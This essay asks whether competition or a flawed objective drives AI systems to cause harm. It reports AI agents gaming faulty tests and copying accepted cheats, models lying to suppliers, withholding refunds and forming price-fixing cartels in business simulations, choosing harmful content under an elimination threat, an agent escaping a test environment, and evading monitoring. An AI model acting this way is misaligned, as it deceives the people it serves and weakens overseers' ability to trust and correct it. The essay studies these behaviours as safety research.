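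Cheating then spread by example. The agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier programs, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted program that cheated in this record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not always stop later agents from cheating, because they could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

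The agents had no reason to beat their teammates, so the cheating didn't require rivalry. The faulty test gave them the wrong objective, but that only partly explains the cheating. The test and the rule against cheating were always there, yet the same model cheated rarely or almost always depending on what it had seen others do.

The number of agents made little difference by itself. When the record was empty, none of the 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of the 159 agents in teams of 256 did. But in networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44 percent of the agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes cheating that spread in a similar way through a shared library of mathematical proofs.

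A single owner could do something about this because it controls the record and the tests. Vaid recommends accepting a program only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents warn the others before anything is accepted. In one experiment, after an honest agent warned its teammates, 20 percent of them still cheated if the record hadn't marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 percent if it had. The choice of model also matters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

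Agents that don't cooperate can also harm themselves in ways that look like a coordination failure. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gave four copies of one model a shared reserve of electricity that partly refilled itself each day. Each copy had to keep its own power supply going and couldn't communicate with the others. The copies preserved the reserve as long as demand was no higher than the most the reserve could replace in a day. When demand was 20 percent higher than that, they asked for too much from the start, and within five to seven rounds the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest. This left all four with less power later.

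Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this a coordination failure, but their own calculations suggest another cause. Four self-interested agents would have preserved the reserve without any agreement if they valued power in the next round 95 percent as much as power now. The models behaved as if they valued future power much less than that. An equally impatient single owner might also drain the reserve. The experiment always used four agents, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better.

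### Adding rivals or a threat

Vending-Bench, a test made by Andon Labs, comes closer to testing an AI without rivals. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which an AI runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The AI orders stock, sets prices and bargains with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. In another version, the Arena, several AI systems run competing businesses.

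According to a summary on the website Claude World, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got a 40 percent discount in this test by falsely telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought from no one else. It also invented quotes from other suppliers, and at the end of the year it listed not paying refunds among its successful strategies. The summary separately describes how Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors into a price-fixing cartel in the Arena.

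Lying to suppliers and withholding refunds can make money whether or not there is another vending machine business. Price-fixing needs competitors, but its purpose is to escape competition, so it isn't an example of rivals forcing each other to sacrifice something. If the competitors stick to the agreement, they set prices much as a monopolist would.

Models can behave very differently when running the same business. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, but didn't lie about refunds or use its supplies to control a competitor. It also made less money. Its successor, Fable 5, behaved worse again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

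However, competition didn't force a business to cheat its customers, at least in the Arena. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and refunded every customer, though it did join price cartels. It made more money than Opus 4.7, which invented quotes and refunded nobody.

These tests can't show exactly how much difference rivals make, which would require counting the lies the same model tells per run with and without competitors. They also can't reveal a proxy failure, because the AI's goal in both versions is simply to make money, and there is no owner with other wishes it could neglect.

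Telling AI models to beat their opponents may affect their behavior more than simply having opponents. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) compares ordinary debates between AI models with debates in which a prompt tells them to compete. Boasting, inflammatory language and aggression appeared mostly after the competition prompt. In the ordinary debates, the models still had opponents, but they boasted only a little and otherwise hardly seemed competitive.

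An experimenter can also do the reverse and threaten an AI with losing its place without giving it rivals. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) had ten models invest in internet memes. In each round, an agent chose a meme and a community to post it in, and earned points based on how people would probably vote. Some memes contained slurs, false claims about public figures or calls for violence. These often earned the most points, but moderators sometimes removed them. In the pressured condition, the agent had to reach a target to stay in the market.

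All ten models chose harmful memes more often under this threat.

| | Harmful choices without the threat | Harmful choices with the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-small | 31% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39% | 61% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31% | 58% |
| Gemma3-12B | 79% | 90% |
| Average of all ten | 43% | 58% |

Removing the threat prevented about a quarter of the harmful choices. Christiano guessed that removing competition would prevent about two thirds of the problem, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. An agent that picked memes at random would also pick some harmful ones, and no version of the experiment gave the agents a better objective. The wrong objective may therefore have caused much less than the remaining three quarters.

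The threat changed the agents' stated reasoning as well as their choices. When models judged 92 memes outside the market, they called 81 of them harmful. Under the threat, their reasoning mentioned harm for only 49 of the same memes. The change began in the first round, so it wasn't a reaction to losing points. When the AI advised a client instead of investing for itself, it recommended harmful memes even more often, though it was more open about the harm.

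The threat didn't reliably help the agents earn more, and six of the ten models got a lower return with it than without it. GPT-5.1's return fell from 351 to 55 percent, partly because moderators removed far more of its posts. In Alexander's examples, competitors give up something they value to gain an advantage, but these agents often gave it up without gaining one. When Sakib and colleagues ran tournaments between agents, the more ethical ones finished higher overall. The less ethical agents didn't seem to learn from this or from having posts removed.

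Sakib and colleagues conclude that the rule about elimination had more effect than the reward or the threatening language. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine models for deception in tasks that involved software tools and found a different pattern. Offering a model something to gain caused the most deception in eight of the nine, while pressure from bad consequences caused the least in seven. Both results may be right, because the studies measure different behavior. But a single actor would still have things to gain after its rivals were gone, so if the *DecepEval* result holds more widely, removing the fear of losing would leave the stronger cause of deception in place.

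### The missing experiment

An experiment has to vary both causes to separate their effects. *When Agents Collude* (2026) comes close to this by comparing agents that work alone with groups, and instructions to behave ethically with instructions to be ruthless. The figures show how often the agents kept deceiving people, averaged over seven models.

| | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical instructions | 7% | 37% |
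| Ruthless instructions | 60% | 83% |

Ruthless instructions alone add 53 percentage points, and working in a group alone adds 30. Together they add 76, slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, 83. Here the two causes partly overlap, whereas in the example based on Christiano's guess most of the harm needed both. But a rate can't go above 100 percent, which limits how much two causes can add. More importantly, these agents were partners rather than rivals, and being ruthless isn't the same as pursuing a bad proxy.

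A better experiment would keep this design but replace the partners with rivals. Suppose AI systems each run a simulated city, and a hidden gold-standard model, like the one in Gao and colleagues' experiment, scores how well the residents live. Some systems get this score as their objective, and others get a proxy, economic output. In each group, half the cities have no rivals, and the rest lose their place to another city if their output falls behind.

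Each city also needs an overseer, either a person or a separate AI, who wants the residents to live well but can't see the hidden score. The overseer reads the output figures and some ordinary reports from residents, and can change the AI's objective or stop it. Without an overseer, as in the last column of the 100-unit example, nobody could learn whether an actor uses its slack.

The four positions make different predictions about how much well-being the residents lose, compared with the best that the city could have achieved.

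| | Right objective, no rivals | Right objective, rivals | Proxy, no rivals | Proxy, rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition is the cause | Little | A lot | Little, because the overseer corrects the AI | A lot |
| The objective is the cause | Little | Little | A lot | A lot |
| The two work together | Little | Some | Some | More than the two previous losses combined |
| A single actor does worse | Little | Little | The most | Less than without rivals |

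None of the experiments above includes all four kinds of city. Sakib and colleagues tested something like the two cities with a proxy objective, if the threat of elimination can stand in for rivals, but no overseer could change their agents' objective. The biggest gap is the city that has the right objective and also has rivals. Critch would expect its residents to lose a great deal, because the city has to keep up with others that sacrifice everything for output. Christiano would expect them to lose little unless protecting them took a large share of the city's resources. An experiment should therefore vary how much output the city gives up to protect its residents, because testing only one amount could make either prediction look right.

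Rivals can reveal mistakes as well as apply pressure, so the experiment should also vary what the overseers know about other cities. Some overseers with rivals should see how residents of the other cities are doing, and some shouldn't. Some overseers without rivals should get the same information about cities that can't threaten them. If they correct their AI and the overseers with neither rivals nor this information don't, a single actor's problem would be that it has no one to compare itself with.

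## Whether a single actor would notice the harm and stop

In the experiment with simulated cities, a bad proxy does little damage if the overseer finds out how it is affecting the residents and changes it. An actor without rivals is free to do this. In the 100-unit example, it keeps nearly everything it could have had if it stops its AI in time. But it has to know that it should stop, and the four positions depend more on whether it would know than on anything else.

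In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Christiano why people would find it hard to take work back from AI systems. The first of Christiano's two reasons was that they would have nobody else to give the work to. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who are uneasy about its general effect on the world have no good way to opt out. He said this might be "a very hard coordination problem."

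The second reason was that people may be unsure whether things are going well. Christiano imagined 10 billion people alongside 100 billion AI systems, each about as capable as a person. By the time people learn that the systems have been working against them, the systems may have taken over the machinery people would need to give the work to anyone else.

Removing rivals solves much of the first problem. A world government that went back to human officials would get less done, which might be painful, but nobody would overthrow it for being slow. The second problem remains, because a government can misread its own situation even without rivals.

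In Christiano's default picture, the world would "gradually drift off the rails" while people understood less and less of what was happening. He expected little fighting because he didn't think people would push back very hard. If they were really unhappy and tried to turn the machines off, he thought violent conflict might result.

He also described a mistake that would be even harder to notice. AI will change how people talk to one another and how they decide what they want. A society that ends up with worse values will be content with them, and there will be no outsider to point out the error. Suppose a world government has its AI raise reported satisfaction, and after thirty years people no longer miss the friendships they gave up. The people who started the program would have called this a loss, but their grandchildren wouldn't report it in a survey.

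### Asking the AI

An actor that can't see the harm could ask its AI to look for it. This idea was central to a 2025 online debate about *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper arguing that institutions may stop serving people once the institutions no longer need them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this would happen if developers could make AI that reliably served its own user at little extra cost. People would ask such an AI what to expect from different ways of running a company or a country. If it predicted that one of them would leave humans with no power, people would choose another. Shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep the power they have, so this wouldn't depend on generosity or a treaty. Greenblatt found it hard to believe that very powerful people would never ask for advice before their own organizations deluded them.

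He conceded that some people might use AI to seize power from others, and that advice might not solve problems that need coordination. His argument is therefore stronger for a single actor than for many competing actors. A world government that received an honest warning about its crime figures could act on it without asking anyone else.

The warning has to be honest. Christiano told Ngo that an AI might learn to do whatever its user would rate highly, and such an AI would describe the crime figures in whatever way pleased the government. Greenblatt was assuming that developers had solved this problem. His argument is therefore a reason to expect a single actor to notice the harm if its AI is well aligned, but it gives little reason to expect this if the AI was trained on a proxy.

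One of the paper's authors asked who would be putting the question to the AI. Companies and governments deploy most AI, and in his view they serve people much less faithfully than they seem to. Even a chief executive or prime minister spends much of the day doing what the institution requires. He imagined somebody asking a polite, law-abiding AI whether humanity was losing control. The AI agrees that there is a problem and the government needs massive reform. It then explains that it can't help with anything that might destabilize the government, because government overseers are watching it, and offers mental health advice instead.

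Greenblatt thought people in charge would be too savvy to hand their organization to an AI that served an abstract mission instead of them. He may be right about the people at the top, but the people who first see that a proxy is doing damage often rank far below them, as the biologists on the Soviet whaling ships did. In a world with many governments, those people might be able to consult an AI from another country, but under a single government every AI might have the same overseers.

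Another participant wondered whether AI would be good at spotting this kind of harm, since developers build the abilities that customers pay for, and slow damage to a society is hard to learn about from training data. An AI could therefore be brilliant at most things and still miss it. The participant also described the opposite view, that if an aligned AI as capable as people can't predict the problem, people can't either, so there is little point in worrying about it. That seems too hasty, because people can know things that no AI has learned. For example, a citizen may be afraid to report a burglary, and no AI will have learned of that fear if nobody has recorded it.

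### An adviser who adds no wisdom

Steven Byrnes, another researcher, was torn between agreeing with Greenblatt and believing in a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". Under this law, if people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences won't create any.

His example was American officials in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. If half of them asked their AI for a way to avoid outlawing tests for the virus, and the other half asked how to follow the letter of the law without embarrassing themselves, testing might stay illegal even though each AI did what its user wanted.

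In his argument about the production web, Christiano held that if a company's AI lets its owners come to ruin, the AI must have been misaligned. Byrnes thought this didn't follow, because people may want to avoid causing trouble, keep a cherished belief, or not think too hard about something. An AI that respects those wishes is serving its owner, even if the owner ends up miserable or dead. On this view, a world government could have a perfectly loyal AI and still ruin what it cares about, because it preferred not to hear about the problem. The British government's reluctance to audit its hospital figures was a mild example of this preference.

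Byrnes then considered a remedy and some objections to it. The AI could give more weight to some wishes than to others, so that avoiding misery counted for more than keeping a comfortable belief. But the AI would then rely on the wisdom of the developers who chose the weights, and they may not be wise either. The AI would also be changing people's minds on purpose, so those people would no longer really control it, and the developers would have to get it right the first time. Byrnes could think of answers to these objections but wasn't sure he believed them.

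Another participant in the debate suggested that people who ignored good advice would lose their influence over the future, while those who listened would keep theirs. If only 1 percent of people listened, humanity might lose 99 percent of its influence, which would be terrible but not a total loss. Byrnes replied that some problems need nearly everyone to be sensible. For example, if half the leaders in a race let their AI negotiate a treaty and the other half think treaties are stupid, the race continues.

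Having a single actor can raise or lower these odds. Suppose a typical leader has an 80 percent chance of heeding a good warning, and that leaders decide independently. If stopping requires a treaty among five great powers, the chance that all five leaders listen is 33 percent, compared with 80 percent for a single world leader. But sometimes only one country needs to listen, because it can show the others that people live better without the proxy. In that case, at least one of the five leaders will almost certainly listen, while a single world leader still has a 20 percent chance of ignoring the warning.

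### When the actor disagrees with itself

Jan Kulveit, lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, has written about what he calls the self-unalignment problem. A person's values conflict with one another, so an AI that tries to serve them has no single target. If the AI helps the person work out what they want and builds on each answer, Kulveit thinks the process could end up almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad.

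He mentioned Scott Alexander's worry about playing this sort of game with a clever moral philosopher. The philosopher might start from Alexander's own values and lead him step by step to the conclusion that angry seagulls should peck out his eyes, so Alexander would rather not play. Kulveit expects AI to be much better at the game than any philosopher.

Byrnes also argued that when a policy has one good effect and one bad one, an AI can draw attention to either, and the person's preference will depend on which it emphasizes. A government that asks whether it should accept some more crime to regain its citizens' trust may therefore get the answer that the AI's phrasing suggests.

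The problem is worse for an organization. Another of the paper's authors imagined a government that uses a slightly superhuman AI. Some officials want the AI's constitution, the document that defines its values, to put world peace first, while others want it to put the country's interests first. They compromise on a muddled mixture, and then rival factions keep trying to edit it. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one particular power structure, and everyone else is permanently marginalized. A world government would have no foreign interests to weigh, but its factions could fight over the constitution in the same way.

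One reply was that people could order the AI not to extrapolate their values to cases where somebody gets tortured or killed. Kulveit conceded that existing AI systems already extrapolate a lot, sometimes with surprisingly sane results, so people may get lucky. An actor with conflicting values can also still recognize a disaster, since hardly any part of a person or a government wants to run out of oxygen. The milder losses in Christiano's original story, where a city gets safer, richer and a little less free every year, are harder to judge. An actor with mixed feelings about that trade may never call it a failure.

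### A cost paid once or forever

Noticing a problem helps only if the actor is willing to make the sacrifices needed to fix it. Greenblatt and one of his critics disagreed about how long those sacrifices would last, and their duration affects how much rivals matter.

The critic imagined two teams, each made up of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives its AI the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. The critic predicted that Team A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in control.

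Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive, and suggested a different version in which B is at a random point between three months behind A and three months ahead. If alignment is already solved, B's AI can seek power exactly as A's does and let its people decide later how to use it. B loses almost nothing by doing this, so it wins nearly half the time. If alignment isn't solved, B might stop for a month to work on it, with perhaps a 50 percent chance of success. B then needs a lead of more than a month, which it has in a third of cases, so its chance of winning with an AI that leaves people in charge is one in six.

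Greenblatt thought the month would be needed only once, because an AI that really wanted to help could do most of the work of aligning its successors. The critic thought the need would recur. He argued that trusting even a perfectly aligned AI without strong evidence is irresponsible, and he expected that evidence to be very expensive, so teams that say "seems aligned, let's ship" would win. He also imagined an AI offering to build a successor that would beat the competition but had only a 90 percent chance of being aligned. People might well accept. If they accepted seven such offers in a row, the chance that every successor was aligned would be less than half.

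The table extends Greenblatt's example on the assumption that each additional month has the same 50 percent chance of solving the problem if earlier months have failed.

| Months spent on alignment | Chance of success with a rival | Chance of success without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 50% |
| 2 | 13% | 75% |
| 3 | 0% | 88% |

If B has a rival, its best option is to spend about a month on the problem and hope that is enough. If B has to spend that time again on each new generation of AI, its lead will eventually run out. Without a rival, B can keep working until it succeeds, and can do the same for the next generation.

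But B keeps going only if it can tell that it hasn't succeeded yet. If a failed attempt looks just like a successful one, B will stop after the first month, and its chance of success will stay at 50 percent. Removing the rival would still have tripled that chance, but B would lose most of what it could have gained by taking more time.

Another participant applied the idea of a permanent cost to ordinary business. One company spends $10,000 a month on a human employee and five AI workers, while another spends the same amount on ten AI workers. Investors back the second company, and the first goes bankrupt even if every AI involved is aligned. Someone replied that this example shows people losing their jobs rather than every human losing control, and that feeding everyone takes only about 1 percent of the world's GDP today, which whoever owned the AI could easily afford. The participant pointed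 out that maintaining current living standards takes much more than food. A monopolist would have no competitor to bankrupt it, so it could keep its human employee if it wanted to.

### How one project might become the single actor

All this assumes that a single actor exists. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, a work in progress, describes one way one could emerge. The first project to build AGI has to decide what constitution the AI should follow, and by default the project's governing board would have the final say. If AGI then improves itself very quickly, the project could gain an enormous lead. It might automate almost the entire economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing similar AI. The board would then be deciding what happened to the world, even if nobody had planned for it to become a government.

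How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and whether one project can manage it without outside help. Other countries might also prevent it by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips.

A single actor that arose this way would start with an objective written during a race. Its board might have written it in a hurry, or might have chosen whatever goal made the AI most useful against competitors. After the competition ended, the board would still be running an AI shaped by it. The board would now be free to fix the problem, but it would have to notice the problem first.

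Some of Forethought's recommendations, which it says it holds only weakly, would make it easier for a single actor to notice the harm and stop. It prefers a project run by several democratic governments, partly because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The governments could also challenge one another's reading of the figures. A private project might end up under the control of a chief executive who had outwitted the board, and whether it recognized the harm and stopped would then depend on what that person was willing to hear.

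Forethought also wants the first arrangement to be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. The founders of Intelsat, an international satellite organization, did something similar. Forethought thinks people will design a better world government after they have thought about it for longer, with help from advanced AI. A fixed date would also force the members to ask whether the project was still doing what they wanted, even if all its reports were excellent. But they would probably use the project's own AI to prepare for the renegotiation, so they would need some information it hadn't shaped.

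### Limits need something to measure

Rivals could also try to coordinate without merging. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits to loosen as safety methods improve. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also credit competition with driving progress and helping prevent a concentration of power.

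*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a post that calls for limits even on perfectly aligned AI, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." This is also a problem for Greenblatt's argument, since a leader who can't follow an adviser's reasoning has to take the advice on trust.

OpenAI argues that developers need shared rules so that the cautious ones don't fall behind. When one of its AI agents escaped from a restricted test environment, the company paused training and testing of its strongest models. Constantin reports that OpenAI says this September pause came "at a real competitive cost." So a company with rivals can notice danger and stop, at least for a while. But an escape is obvious, unlike the slow loss of something nobody measures.

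Altman and Brockman suggest defining the limits with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that always chose between two equally likely continuations would have a perplexity of 2. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), wants developers to promise not to go below a certain score until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects current alignment checks to work less well as scores improve, and models to become more aware that they are being tested. If he is right, the owners of an AI will become less able to notice when something is wrong as it becomes more capable.

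Perplexity is a proxy for how dangerous or uncontrollable AI becomes, which people want to limit but nobody can measure directly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by sharing his company's figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also describes three drawbacks of using perplexity as a limit.

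Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to do this. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns from rewards to write code, solve problems and behave as an assistant. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, includes his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model.

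The second drawback is that developers could easily worsen the score without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would catch that trick, but there are probably subtler ones. It may also be unclear what counts as a trick, since a developer might have other reasons to change how it trains a model.

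Kaplan's third drawback is that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Reinforcement learning optimizes a reward, so a limit meant to make AI safer could lead developers to optimize proxies harder. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

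Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable either. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more of them. If two models each have a total of 1,000 units of uncertainty about a passage, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their averages per token are 1 and 0.71, so the second model seems better. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fix this fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same data.

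A single actor would have only some of these problems.

| Problem with the score | Would a single actor have it? |
|---|---|
| Companies' scores aren't comparable | No, if it tests all its models the same way |
| Developers can worsen the score on purpose | Less often, though a department that wanted to keep going might do it |
| The score leaves out reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Unused discoveries pile up, so progress may jump when the limit ends | Yes, unless it also slows down the research |

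Separate companies need a numerical limit because they don't trust one another. A rule like "Don't build anything you can't control" is closer to what they want, but each would suspect the others of interpreting it loosely. A single actor could slow down whenever it felt uneasy, without proving anything to anyone. But it would probably still set a numerical limit, because its thousands of engineers would need to know where to stop, and some of them would be judged on how much they got done.

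Kaplan would add measurements such as a model's overall ability after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company uses its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify these measurements. Adding measurements leaves less out, but whatever remains unmeasured could still suffer, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

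Competition also limits outside checks. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. OpenAI had the same concern about publishing its perplexity scores. Pachocki, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), says that publishing them shows competitors where the company stands, but that shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify it.

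An actor without competitors would not have this reason for secrecy, though it might prefer to hide embarrassing results. It would still have to interpret its results. METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. Both groups were experts with unusual access, and they were looking for one specific thing.

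Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit on perplexity, preferably with an independent body to judge whether companies comply. They expect people to notice the worst cheating and improve the standard over time. This is much like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of regularly updating the objective. Both work only if somebody checks often enough and can tell when the measure no longer tracks what it used to.
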